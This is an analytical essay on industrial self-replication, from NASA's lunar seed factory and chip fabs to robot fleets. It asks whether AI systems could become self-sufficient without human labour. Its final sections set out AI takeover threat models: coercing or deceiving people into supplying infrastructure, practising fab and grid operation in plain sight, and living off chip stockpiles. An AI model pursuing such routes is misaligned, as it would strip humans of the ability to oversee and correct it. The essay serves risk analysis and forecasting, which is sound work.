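The 24-day figure looks like a mistake. In that time the machine makes about 35,000 chips, which would weigh as much as the machine only if each chip weighed several ounces. If the machine weighs three tons and a packaged chip weighs one gram, the machine needs three million minutes, or 5.7 years, to make its own weight in chips.

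A designer can't work out the replication time from either figure, because chips are only a small part of a chip-making machine. If the machine contains three ounces of chips, at one gram per chip, it can make all 85 in under an hour and a half. The remaining three tons of lenses, pumps, motors and steel are the hard part, and other machines have to make them.

The illustration also treats chip-making as the work of one machine. In a real chip factory, a silicon wafer passes through many kinds of machine that deposit films, print patterns, etch, implant, polish and inspect. Others then cut the wafer into chips and package them. This typically takes two to three months, so no chip is finished in the first minute. The factory also needs a clean room, very pure water, and suppliers of wafers, gases and spare parts. In a self-replicating system, all of this counts as producing equipment.

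### NASA's electronics plant

The NASA team included a chip plant in the lunar seed. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* estimates its mass at 7,000 kilograms and its power draw at perhaps 20 kilowatts. The plant would make up 7% of the seed's mass and use about 1% of its nominal power, less than the seed's central computer uses. Both estimates come from a 1980 personal communication, and the appendix doesn't break them down by machine.

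*Automated Space Manufacturing Facility* (1982), another chapter of the NASA study, explains how chips might be made on the Moon and argues that the conventional method is infeasible there. On Earth, a chip factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called photoresist, projects a pattern onto it, washes part of the film away, and treats the exposed silicon. Photoresist consists largely of hydrocarbons, which are rare on the Moon and deteriorate quickly in space. Many of the other chemicals contain elements that occur in lunar soil only in parts per million or per billion.

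The chapter proposes using ion, laser and electron beams instead. A computer-controlled ion beam would implant the doping elements (the traces that set silicon's electrical properties) in the wafer, and a laser would repair the resulting damage to the crystal. Another ion beam would etch the surface in a trace of argon, and an electron beam would evaporate aluminium to form the wiring. The lunar vacuum would help with these processes, although it makes plaster casting harder. For the rest of the electronics, the chapter suggests aluminium capacitors, titanium resistors and circuit boards cut from basalt.

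A fine beam is slow, however, because it treats one spot at a time. Heavily doped regions of a chip typically receive about 10<sup>15</sup> ions per square centimetre, which carry a charge of 160 microcoulombs. A beam of 10 nanoamperes, an illustrative figure, needs 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours, to deliver this charge. If each chip has one square centimetre of such doping, 1,000 chips take about six months. That could be acceptable for a factory that needs 1,000 simple controllers per copy, but one that needs 100,000 would have to build dozens of beam machines.

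In the chapter, the team assumed that lunar silicon could be turned into pure crystals. They thought this was reasonable, but did not know exactly how it would be done.

It also matters whether the factory can copy the chip plant. Suppose it can't, and each 100-ton factory contains 100 kilograms of chips. Sending a 7-ton plant from Earth then saves launch mass only after it has supplied chips for 70 copies. If the plant also makes the circuit boards and other components, for a total of one ton per factory, it saves mass after seven copies.

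### A modern fab

The finest patterns on today's leading chips come from extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. According to Intel's *EUV*, one machine has 100,000 parts and weighs nearly 200 tons. This is almost 30 times the mass of NASA's entire electronics plant and about twice that of the seed. (ASML has since introduced a larger generation.)

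Engineers Ireland's *Fab news* describes the arrival of such a machine at Intel's plant in Leixlip. It came from Oregon in four cargo aircraft and has 3,000 cables, 40,000 bolts and more than a mile of hosing. Designing and preparing the building for it took 18 months.

A fab needs several lithography machines and hundreds of other machines. A new leading-edge fab costs on the order of $20 billion and can draw 100 megawatts or more. 100 megawatts is 5,000 times the power of NASA's plant and about 60 times that of the whole seed.

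ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 44,000 full-time employees and sales of 535 systems that year, or about 82 employees per system. This ratio overstates the labour in each new system because many employees do research or maintain older machines, but it also leaves out everyone who works for a supplier. ASML reports 5,100 suppliers across the whole company. Fewer must contribute to a single EUV machine, though those suppliers have suppliers of their own.

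The comparison with NASA's plant is somewhat unfair because a leading fab supplies millions of devices, while the lunar plant would supply one new factory a year with chips of 1980 quality. But chip-making equipment doesn't shrink in proportion to demand. A factory needs the same 200-ton machine to make ten chips with EUV patterns as it does to make ten million.

Even basic chip-making may require far more than 7 tons. In the lunar industry that Metzger and colleagues modelled, the third generation makes 80 tons of construction equipment so that the fourth can build dust-free laboratories for lithography and other advanced electronics work. They set aside another 10 tons of metal to reinforce the buildings. These 90 tons don't include the machines inside. The first chips would have fewer transistors for their size than chips from Earth.

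### From one chip back to chips

To make the chip that controls a robot's motor, the lunar factory would need extremely pure silicon. A cubic centimetre of silicon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, and a lightly doped wafer has roughly 10<sup>15</sup> doping atoms in the same volume, or one in 50 million. Silicon that is 99.9999% pure still contains 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> foreign atoms per cubic centimetre, 50 times as many as the designer adds on purpose. Not all of them affect the current, but enough do to make the chip unpredictable. Chip-makers therefore use silicon with nine to eleven nines of purity, which allows at most one foreign atom in a billion. The gases that touch the wafer have to be similarly clean, typically with impurities in the parts per billion.

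Reaching this purity usually involves turning the silicon into a gas, distilling it and depositing it again as a solid. Another machine then melts the solid and slowly pulls a single crystal out of the melt. To check the purification, the factory needs instruments that can detect impurities at one part in a billion. Both these instruments and the crystal puller normally need chips to work.

Printing the pattern depends on chips more directly. According to ASML's *Mechanics and mechatronics*, sensors in its machines measure positions 20,000 times a second with an accuracy of 60 picometres, less than the width of a silicon atom. The stage that carries the wafer floats on magnets and accelerates at up to 7 g. The control system has 50 microseconds to act on each measurement before the next arrives, which is too fast for a person or a mechanical governor. ASML buys control electronics, sensors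 and lasers from other companies, according to the trade publication Silicon Canals. The motor controller therefore depends on a lithography machine whose own controllers were made in a fab.

The seed can bring the first set of chips, just as it can bring the first ball bearings for the grinder that makes them. This works only if the plant's own chips are good enough to run its machines. A plant that makes chips like those of 1980 could maintain equipment from 1980, but it couldn't replace a failed processor in a modern lithography machine.

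Chipmaking can also begin without existing chips. Engineers made the first integrated circuits around 1960 without any, using hand-operated equipment. A replicating system could in principle follow the same path, provided it can work with the simple electronics available at the start.

### Older and larger transistors

The most conservative way to reduce the dependence is to make older types of chips, whose larger transistors tolerate more dust, less accurate optics and less exact doping. Such chips are good enough for many purposes. The 8051, a small processor that engineers have put into machines since 1980, has about 2,200 logic gates (the elementary circuits that combine ones and zeros), according to Ellery, and it can easily control a motor.

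Older equipment also lasts. ASML states that almost every lithography system it has ever shipped is still in use, and it refurbishes older models for resale. But ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, so these machines have lasted with expert help and a supply of spare parts. An older fab still needs pure silicon, photoresist and chips for its controls.

Larger transistors add little to the size and power use of a motor controller, but a great deal to those of a chip that computes a lot. Nvidia's A100, an AI accelerator from 2020, has 54 billion transistors on a chip of 826 square millimetres. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2002 had 55 million on 146 square millimetres. At the Pentium's density, the A100's transistors would cover two 300-millimetre wafers.

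The older circuits also use more power, because the energy for each switching operation is proportional to a circuit's capacitance times the square of its voltage. They are about 13 times larger in each direction, which raises capacitance by roughly the same factor, and they use up to twice the voltage. At twice the voltage, each operation would take roughly 50 times the energy. An accelerator that draws 400 watts would then need about 20 kilowatts to run at the same speed, as much as NASA's entire electronics plant.

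### Vacuum tubes and printed motors

Ellery, in *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2022), rejects making chips on the Moon altogether. He cites the shortage of reagents there, the tightly controlled conditions and extreme temperatures that manufacture requires, the cost of fabs, and the harm that lunar heat, cold and radiation do to chips. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) reaches the same conclusion. The objection about harm to chips is weak, since spacecraft on the Moon already use chips with heaters and shielding. The shortage of reagents applies mainly to conventional manufacture, which the NASA team also rejected. The controlled conditions and the cost of fabs are harder to answer, and using beams instead of chemicals doesn't remove them.

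Ellery would replace transistors with vacuum tubes. In a tube, a hot tungsten cathode emits electrons, a nickel anode attracts them, and a nickel grid between the two controls how many get through. Including its glass or ceramic envelope and wiring, the tube needs only a handful of materials. All of them are on his list of lunar materials, although the tungsten and nickel would have to come from meteorites.

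Vacuum tubes take up far more room than transistors. Ellery cites ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, which had almost 17,500 tubes, weighed over 25 tonnes and drew 150 kilowatts. It would take up a quarter of the lunar seed's mass and draw four times as much power as the seed's central computer, while doing far less computing. Ellery agrees that such a computer is not feasible for lunar infrastructure.

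He therefore proposes analogue neural networks, in which the circuit is the program. Each artificial neuron adds up voltages from other neurons, weighted by adjustable resistances. Such a network needs no central processor and tolerates inaccurate components better than digital logic does. A 3D printer would build the circuits by following instructions stored in magnetic core memory, which holds each bit in a small magnetic ring.

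Ellery argues that these networks grow much more slowly than conventional processors as tasks become harder, but the theorem he cites doesn't support this. It shows that a neural network can do the work of a logic circuit with z gates in fewer layers, using on the order of z<sup>1+e</sup> neurons, where e is greater than zero. The network may therefore be faster, but it could need more neurons than the circuit has gates.

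Ellery's first simulated network had two input neurons, three hidden ones and one output. Each adjustable resistance used two vacuum tubes, so a machine with as many tubes as ENIAC could have at most 8,750 adjustable resistances, even if it used tubes for nothing else. That might be enough for a small rover to avoid obstacles, the kind of task he has in mind.

The weight of core memory is another obstacle. The NASA team estimated that the seed would need 272 billion bits of memory, but thought the real number was probably lower. Core memory stores each bit in a magnetic ring. At half a milligram per ring, 272 billion bits would weigh 136 tons, more than the seed itself. A factory with tube electronics would need far shorter descriptions and maps, or would have to import its memory.

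Power electronics and motors are more promising targets than microchips because they must carry large currents but don't need to compute. In his 2020 paper on biological machines, Ellery describes how his group printed a motor's magnetic core from plastic filled with iron particles. Coils printed from copper-filled plastic carried small currents but melted at the currents a motor needs. Etched copper foil worked in a flat motor. The group had not yet completed a fully printed motor, and the versions that worked relied on manual assembly, copper and rare-earth magnets, all of which a lunar factory would have to replace. Ellery said in the Space.com article *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* that the electronics would probably take much longer than the motor.

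### Molecular manufacturing

Freitas and Merkle think the chip problem applies only to large machines. Molecular manufacturing would build objects by placing atoms or small groups of atoms one at a time. Their example is Eric Drexler's design for a microscopic manipulator arm, which has about 4 million atoms in about 50 parts. At a million atoms a second, the arm would take about four seconds to place as many atoms as it contains. They call this an improvement of six orders of magnitude over the 24 days for the chip-making machine.

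They also give the arm a producer-to-product ratio of 50, against 35,000 for the chip machine. The two ratios measure different things, since the 50 compares the arm with one of its own parts and the 35,000 compares a machine with all the chips inside it.

Nobody has built the arm, and the four seconds cover only placing the atoms, not supplying suitable molecules, assembling the parts or directing the arm's movements. If the arm misplaced one atom in a million, a copy would contain four errors on average, and only about 2% of copies would have none.

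Power also limits copying speed. If each kilogram of arms took as much energy to make as a kilogram of *E. coli*, 48 megajoules, copying in four seconds would require 12 megawatts per kilogram. This is 300 times what the bacterium uses at its fastest, and the arms would have to shed most of it as heat. A real system might therefore be thousands of times slower, though it would still replicate within hours. The drawback of this route is that it would replace an existing, though difficult, industry with one that does not yet exist.

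### When the controller is a large AI model

Chips are a small part of a lunar robot, which mostly moves and lifts. The humanoid robots in Metzger and colleagues' design weigh 150 kilograms, including 15 kilograms of electronics. Simple chips can control the motors, and a cruder controller might make the robot slower or clumsier without stopping it from working.

If the system's controller is a large AI model, it needs microchips, the hardest "vitamin" (imported part) to make locally. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, a common unit in current data centres, holds 72 accelerators, weighs about 1.4 tons and draws about 120 kilowatts. Most of the mass is metal and cooling equipment, so a factory could make nearly all of the rack by mass and still be unable to run any part of the model without imported chips.

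The low-technology alternatives don't scale to this use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and run, has 117 billion adjustable weights. With two vacuum tubes per weight, as in Ellery's circuit, it would need 234 billion tubes, which would weigh more than 2 million tons at 10 grams each.

It is uncertain how long existing accelerators would last. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Faults in the accelerators or their memory caused about 59% of the interruptions, which is roughly one fault a year for every ten accelerators. The rate of permanent losses would be lower, because a restart fixes some faults and technicians can repair others. The chips were also fairly new and under heavy load, so the figures are a poor guide to how often older chips would fail.

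Companies also estimate the useful life of their servers for accounting purposes. From January 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half. These periods reflect when a newer machine becomes a better investment, so an owner who can't buy new chips has no reason to discard working ones when the period ends.

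The table gives the share of accelerators that would still work if a constant fraction of the survivors failed permanently each year.

| Permanent failures per year | Working after 10 years | Working after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |

No published data cover a fleet of modern accelerators old enough to show which row is most accurate. The failure rate would probably rise with age, and fans, pumps and power supplies may fail before the chips do. But an operator could run the chips cooler and more slowly, and take parts from dead machines.

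A system that only has to keep a capable model running doesn't need the newest fab, because useful models can run on older chips. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and designed it to fit on a single accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia has sold an A100 with that much memory since late 2020, and its processor was made without EUV. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs 16 gigabytes, which some data-centre accelerators already had in 2016. Older chips are slower and use more energy per answer, and the strongest models need many accelerators working together.

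Training a new model takes much more hardware. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or 240 H100s running for a year. The A100 is roughly a third as fast, so the same run would need about 750 A100s for a year, not counting earlier experiments.

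## Which kinds of closure an independent AI would need

NASA's proposed 100-ton lunar seed would have had to carry everything it couldn't make from lunar soil. An AI system on Earth would not have to achieve closure within such a small mass, because it would start among working mines, power stations, chip factories and full warehouses. These facilities already supply one another with nearly everything they need, but people run them. Whether an AI could manage without people depends mainly on whether machines could do that work.

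### A test for independence

A useful way to define independence is to ask what would keep working, and for how long, if all human labour stopped. In her essay *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips the AIs run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

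This standard is demanding because it requires growth without a time limit. An AI that kept itself running for ten years and then failed would not meet it, although it would be independent for any purpose that took less than ten years. A claim of independence therefore has to specify a state (running, maintaining, replicating or growing) and a period.

The test depends on which machines exist, as well as on what an AI could do with the right equipment. Cotra describes a world where AI could run power stations through robots, but nobody has deployed the robots and people still do the work. If the people died, the AI might not be able to build robots before the grid failed. She considers this dependence an advantage of the definition, because she expects companies to automate their work as soon as they can.

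Nobody can run the full experiment, in which everyone stops work at once. Even while Fanuc's robot plant ran unattended, people were at work at its suppliers and at the power company. Every plant might pass a trial like Fanuc's on its own, and all of them might still fail in the full experiment. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still help here and there, and it is unclear how easily those people could be replaced.

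### Dependence and bargaining power

A system that needs human labour may still get it by trade, deception or coercion. Needing that labour would not necessarily put humans in control of the system, just as farmers have seldom governed the cities that have always depended on them for food.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) suggests that people could use their physical abilities as leverage for as long as AI systems can't sustain themselves, and might deliberately delay AI self-sufficiency to keep that leverage. This works only if people know whom they are working for, can agree to stop, and can tolerate the harm that stopping causes. A technician who gets a normal work order from a normal company has no reason to refuse it. A power station's crew who cut off a data centre may also cut off a hospital on the same grid.

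The number of people an AI depends on also matters. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population. If automation reduced this to thousands or hundreds, she said, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would become important. The AI would still depend entirely on human labour, but most of humanity would have lost its leverage.

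Loss of control is a separate question, because an AI could be beyond human control while people still ran its power stations. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while depending on humans for key physical tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

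### Human labour as the missing import

The world economy has no outside suppliers if the system boundary includes people, but if it includes only the machines, labour becomes an import. The economy's closure ratio by mass is still 100%, because labour adds no mass to the product. But according to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, removing all human workers from any major sector would cut its output to zero. Combine harvesters, for example, have made farmers far more productive but would sit idle without them.

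An independent AI would need to replace only some human workers. Most of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers grow food, build homes, teach, sell things or care for other people, and machines need none of this. Tens of millions of people would be about 1% of the total, but it is hard to say exactly who belongs to that 1%. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that making chips also takes ores, logistics and many thousands of components, which are difficult to separate from the rest of the economy. If robots replaced technicians, the AI would no longer need the farms that feed the technicians or the schools that train them, but it would need factories to make and repair the robots.

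The work consists of physical labour, skill and judgement. Some of the physical labour is easy to overlook because it happens outside factories. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), data centres and power grids depend on constant work by electricians, utility crews and field technicians. To replace these workers, the system needs robots, with parts closure for both the robots and the machines they maintain. Skill is mostly a problem of information closure, because much of what workers know is not in any manual.

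Control closure includes judgement, which an independent AI would need for managing the whole economy as well as each machine. Without people, most existing factories would have no customers, so the AI would have to decide which ones to keep open, which to strip for parts, and where to send the steel that used to go into cars.

### How many robots

If 30 million people working 40 hours a week could do all the work an AI population needs, 10 million robots working at human speed for 120 hours a week could replace them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

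Denain and Rivière think that if robots became capable enough to set off a surge in demand at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit they found is the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers don't require clean rooms, so their supply should be much easier to expand than that of chips.

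A fleet of 10 million therefore seems possible within several years of such a surge, as long as the robots last.

| Average life of a robot | Replacements a year for a fleet of 10 million |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 million |
| 1 year | 10 million |
| 3 months | 40 million |
| 1 week | 520 million |

In Lee's example, a robot has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Replacing just the motor would be much cheaper than replacing the robot, but the fleet would still need 520 million motors a year and something to install them. He compares this with a human body, which can work for decades.

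In their Epoch AI estimates, Denain and Rivière also assume that people run the robot factories. They estimate that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. That is small compared with the fleet, but it doesn't include everyone at the suppliers, whom a system without people would also have to replace.

The robots would not have to work exactly as people do. Lee thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses that have no sense of touch, and that a robot's tools could bolt directly onto its arm. Using simpler hands is like using a bushing instead of a ball bearing. Each robot is easier to build, but somebody has to modify the other machines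 before the people leave.

### What each state requires

The table shows how much closure an AI would need after all human labour stopped. "Stock" means anything the AI inherited, including spare parts, scrap and idle machines.

| Kind of closure | Running | Maintaining | Replicating | Growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | None, apart from consumables such as coolant, because the machines already exist | Partial with stock, since scrap and stored metal can cover wear for years | Partial with stock for a few copies, full for an unlimited series | Full, because growth uses up any stock |
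| Parts | None until an essential part fails | Partial with stock, if it includes the right spares | Partial with stock for a few copies, since each needs its own chips | Full, because each doubling needs more parts than the last |
| Energy | Partial with stock, because existing power plants can supply the power while they have fuel | Partial with stock, since power plants need spares too | Partial while the inherited grid has capacity to spare, then full | Full, because new machines soon need new power plants |
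| Information | Partial, covering how to operate the equipment in use | Partial, covering diagnosis and repair as well | Partial for copies from stored parts, full for an unlimited series | Full, including how to use new sites and poorer ores |
| Control | Full for the equipment in use, because nobody else can respond to faults | Full, including repairs | Full, including construction and testing | Full, including planning and surveying |

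A stockpile can substitute for closure in materials, parts or energy for a while. Using stored information doesn't deplete it, although it may be incomplete or go out of date. Control is the hardest to store, because prepared responses don't help with a fault that nobody foresaw.

Control would therefore fail first today. If all human labour stopped, current AI systems would probably keep running for days or perhaps weeks. The electricity supply depends on people to balance supply with demand, repair lines and deal with faults at power plants. Data centres have backup generators, but typically only enough diesel for a day or a few days. The last data centre could lose power while there were still plenty of unused chips in storage.

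A small site could last much longer if robots could look after it. Nvidia's rack of 72 accelerators draws 120 kilowatts. Based on the panel figures used earlier for energy payback, supplying that much power on average over a year would take about 4,200 square metres of solar panels, weighing about 49 tons. Batteries for a 14-hour night would weigh a little over 8 tons. Cooling, cloudy weather and winter might double or triple these amounts, but the installation would still be small. If 5% of the surviving accelerators failed permanently each year, about 43 of the 72 would still work after ten years.

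To run independently for a decade, such a site would need robots that could clean panels, replace pumps and repair each other, and a stock of parts for these jobs. It would not need a mine or a chip factory, so it could be independent in this sense without being able to make new chips.

### Forecasts of self-sufficiency

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do without people differ by decades.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
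|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January 2026 | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Lee | 2026 | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance of never |
| Yamakawa | July 2024 | Could take more than a century at current technology levels |

Yamakawa's estimate is weak evidence because it is based on what language models wrote in 2024 rather than on a study of the technologies. He listed 21 necessary technologies with the help of ChatGPT, then asked several language models to rate the difficulty of each. The highest rating was for problems that might take more than a century to solve. The list is more useful than the forecast, since it includes self-diagnosis, spare parts and the upkeep of semiconductor factories along with better-known problems such as energy supply.

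Part of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about what limits robots. Cotra thinks the main problem is their control software, which could improve as quickly as other AI has. Lee puts more weight on hands, reliability and the cost of repairs. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities and 100 million to a billion affordable robots. He cites sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years before the debate and still haven't, and self-driving cars, which took far longer than expected to get from handling 99% of cases to nearly all of them.

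Lee's number of robots is much higher than the 10 million in the earlier example because he is thinking of replacing people throughout the economy. Supporting only the AI population would take fewer robots, which favours Cotra's earlier date. But Lee's driving example favours a later one, because an independent system has to handle the rare cases itself. Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) adds another reason for caution. Language models learn from existing text, whereas robots need detailed records of touch, motion and contact, which are expensive and slow to collect.

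Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

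Cotra's reply is reasonable, but trial and error in a chip factory is slow. Thirty consecutive rounds of full trials would take five to seven and a half years at two to three months per wafer. An AI could save a great deal of time by running many wafers in parallel and testing single steps separately, but it would still have to wait for some results, however fast it could think.

Cotra's 2026 Planned Obsolescence post divides the path to automation into three thresholds. At adequacy, machines can produce something without any human help. At parity, removing the AIs would slow a sector down more than removing the humans. At supremacy, removing the humans would increase output. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Automating AI production (the chips, factories and power plants) would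 come afterwards and would mostly require building enough robots and putting AI in charge of them.

Adequacy in AI production would not necessarily sustain the existing AI population. Suppose that chip factories normally produce half as many accelerators each year as are already installed, but only 1% of that number without people, or 0.5% of the original fleet. If 5% of working accelerators fail each year, the fleet would shrink to a tenth of its original size, where production would match losses and the AI would be self-sustaining.

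Rapid progress in software doesn't determine when the physical work will follow. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build factories. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, disputes the first kind of limit, arguing that better researchers use computing power more efficiently. Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that AI can speed up its own development as long as its output can serve as the necessary inputs, but that any other input it needs eventually becomes a bottleneck.

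### Growth without workers

Binder calculated how fast an economy could grow once machines did all the work. He used US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. In his model, output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as he assumed, the growth rate would hardly change.

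This is good evidence that making robots would take up only a small part of a large economy's output. It doesn't show that robots could do all the work, which Binder assumes. The tables also record purchases in dollars and group many products together, so a single missing chip-making machine would hardly show in them.

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people replaced by machines could move to the remaining tasks. This is a sensible answer to the claim that a few difficult tasks would prevent rapid growth, but it doesn't show that the larger economy could run without people. If all human labour stopped, nobody would do the remaining tasks, and if any of them were essential, output would fall to zero.

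Raw materials would not be a serious limit at first, since mining accounts for only about 1% of output. The main exception is oil. Without fossil fuels, Binder expects output to double in closer to two years than one. This fits the earlier limit from energy payback, since growth of 50% a year means doubling in about 17 months.

Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide such an expansion into three phases: first AI directs human workers, then autonomous machines replicate, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. They also discuss a case for doubling times of a week. To double that fast, a solar-powered system would need panels that took only about ten days to generate the energy used to make them. This would require technology closer to bacteria than to existing factories.

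Growth would be slower at first. Binder estimates that if AI capable of all human work arrived today, total production would take several years to double, because robots are few and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years. During this period people would still do much of the work, and Binder thinks factories might even hire more of them.

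### The argument from industrial dependence

Some people conclude from this that an AI takeover would be self-defeating. In 2022, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which everyone on Earth falls dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues in a blog post responding to him that if this happened in a society like the present one, the AI would probably doom itself too, because nobody would maintain the grid or make new chips.

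AI Impacts applies the argument only to killing everyone. Extended to takeover in general, it has six premises:

1. AI systems need human labour to keep their hardware working.
2. They could not prepare to do without it unless people noticed in time.
3. Their stocks would run out before they could replace it.
4. A takeover would cut off the supply of human labour.
5. They could not make do with a much smaller or cruder industry.
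6. An AI with long-term goals would not knowingly destroy what keeps it running.

The narrower argument about extinction is much stronger than the general one. Cotra, who works on AI takeover risk, accepts that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last human, or they would not survive either. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction. It would need to have extinction as an objective, control key physical systems, persuade people to help and hide what it was doing, and be able to carry on without human support. He includes the last because some people would survive the collapse of society, so the AI would have to keep acting afterwards. This is a lower standard than Cotra's, which requires indefinite growth, because the AI would only have to keep running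 until everyone was dead.

All sides in this debate agree that AI systems need human labour now, but robots may replace that labour before any conflict arises. Companies have a strong incentive to build them. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour, around the clock, would pay for itself in six weeks, or in 25 weeks if it replaced only 40 hours of labour a week. Lee replies that it will usually be cheaper to automate 95–99% of a job with a specialised machine and pay a person to do the rest. If 30 million people now do the necessary work, automating 99% of it would still leave work for the equivalent of 300,000 people, and they would have to be in the right places, since a mine in Chile can't use a spare technician in Taiwan. Lee's reply could well hold for decades. But his median estimate for self-sufficiency is 50 years, so even on his view, the protection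 people get from AI needing their labour is probably temporary.

AI Impacts argues that an AI could not rely on untested skills, so it would have to practise making semiconductors and maintaining a power grid before it could safely do without people. Humans would find this practice much easier to detect than a hidden goal. But the AI might not need to hide it, because running chip factories and power grids could be its job. Companies would pay for the practice and count it as a success. One answer is to keep track of which jobs still need people. Cotra wants someone to map the whole AI production stack, including how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs, and to follow that number over time. A fall in the number of people still needed would be a warning sign, but people would have to act on it while automation was making them money.

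Stocks might last longer than the argument assumes. AI Impacts gives GPUs, the chips most AI systems run on, a life of five to seven years. But an AI that inherited the world's AI chips might need only a small share of them. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, about 1% of the original stock would still work after 44 years. The real time would probably be shorter because old chips fail more often, though unused ones might last longer. A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained more generally that it overlooked obvious partial solutions, and said the interesting question is how long an AI would need before it could do without people.

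Stocks help only a system that can use them. Robots would have to find the spare chips, transport them, install them and keep the power on. An AI relying on stocks would also have to close every essential gap before the first essential stock ran out. Stocks therefore let an AI start with only the ability to maintain its equipment and learn to replicate it later, but they don't make up for a lack of robots.

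The premise that a takeover would cut off human labour is the weakest. A new government usually wants the power stations to stay open, and most of their staff keep coming to work. People might go on supplying an AI because it paid them, because they didn't know what they were supporting, or because refusing would also cut off their own food and electricity. According to Cotra, the misaligned AI in *AI 2027* gets humans to provide the infrastructure it needs to become self-sufficient. Lee agrees that AI could in theory run a society in which people with cameras and earpieces followed its instructions, at least a decade before robots could do everything. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. AI Impacts similarly argues that winning over everyone with the relevant skills worldwide would be much harder than persuading a selected few.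 These are good reasons to think such an arrangement would be hard to maintain, but an AI's dependence on people doesn't by itself show that they would refuse to help it.

An AI might also accept a smaller and cruder industry than today's. It would not need cars, clothes or the newest phones, and it could run on older chips. However, even an old chip factory is hard to reproduce, and simpler electronics such as vacuum tubes could not run a large model. An AI that used cruder chips might have to use a smaller model, which might not be capable enough to manage the industry. Nobody has worked out the smallest industry that could both support a capable AI and reproduce its own equipment.

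Cotra suggests that very capable AI might avoid this problem by developing small, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Microscopic replication without factories is possible, since living cells do it. Lee thinks the technology might take decades to develop, and an AI would need present industry and its workers until then. If the technology worked, most of the evidence about chip factories and humanoid robots would be irrelevant to whether an AI could be independent.

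Even if the argument holds on all these points, an AI might not act on it. AI Impacts notes that some people kill others and themselves, and that an AI without long-term goals would have no particular reason to protect its own future. It replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power. But an AI with long-term goals could still wrongly believe that its robots could maintain the grid, especially if it had tested them only while human crews were still there to handle rare faults.
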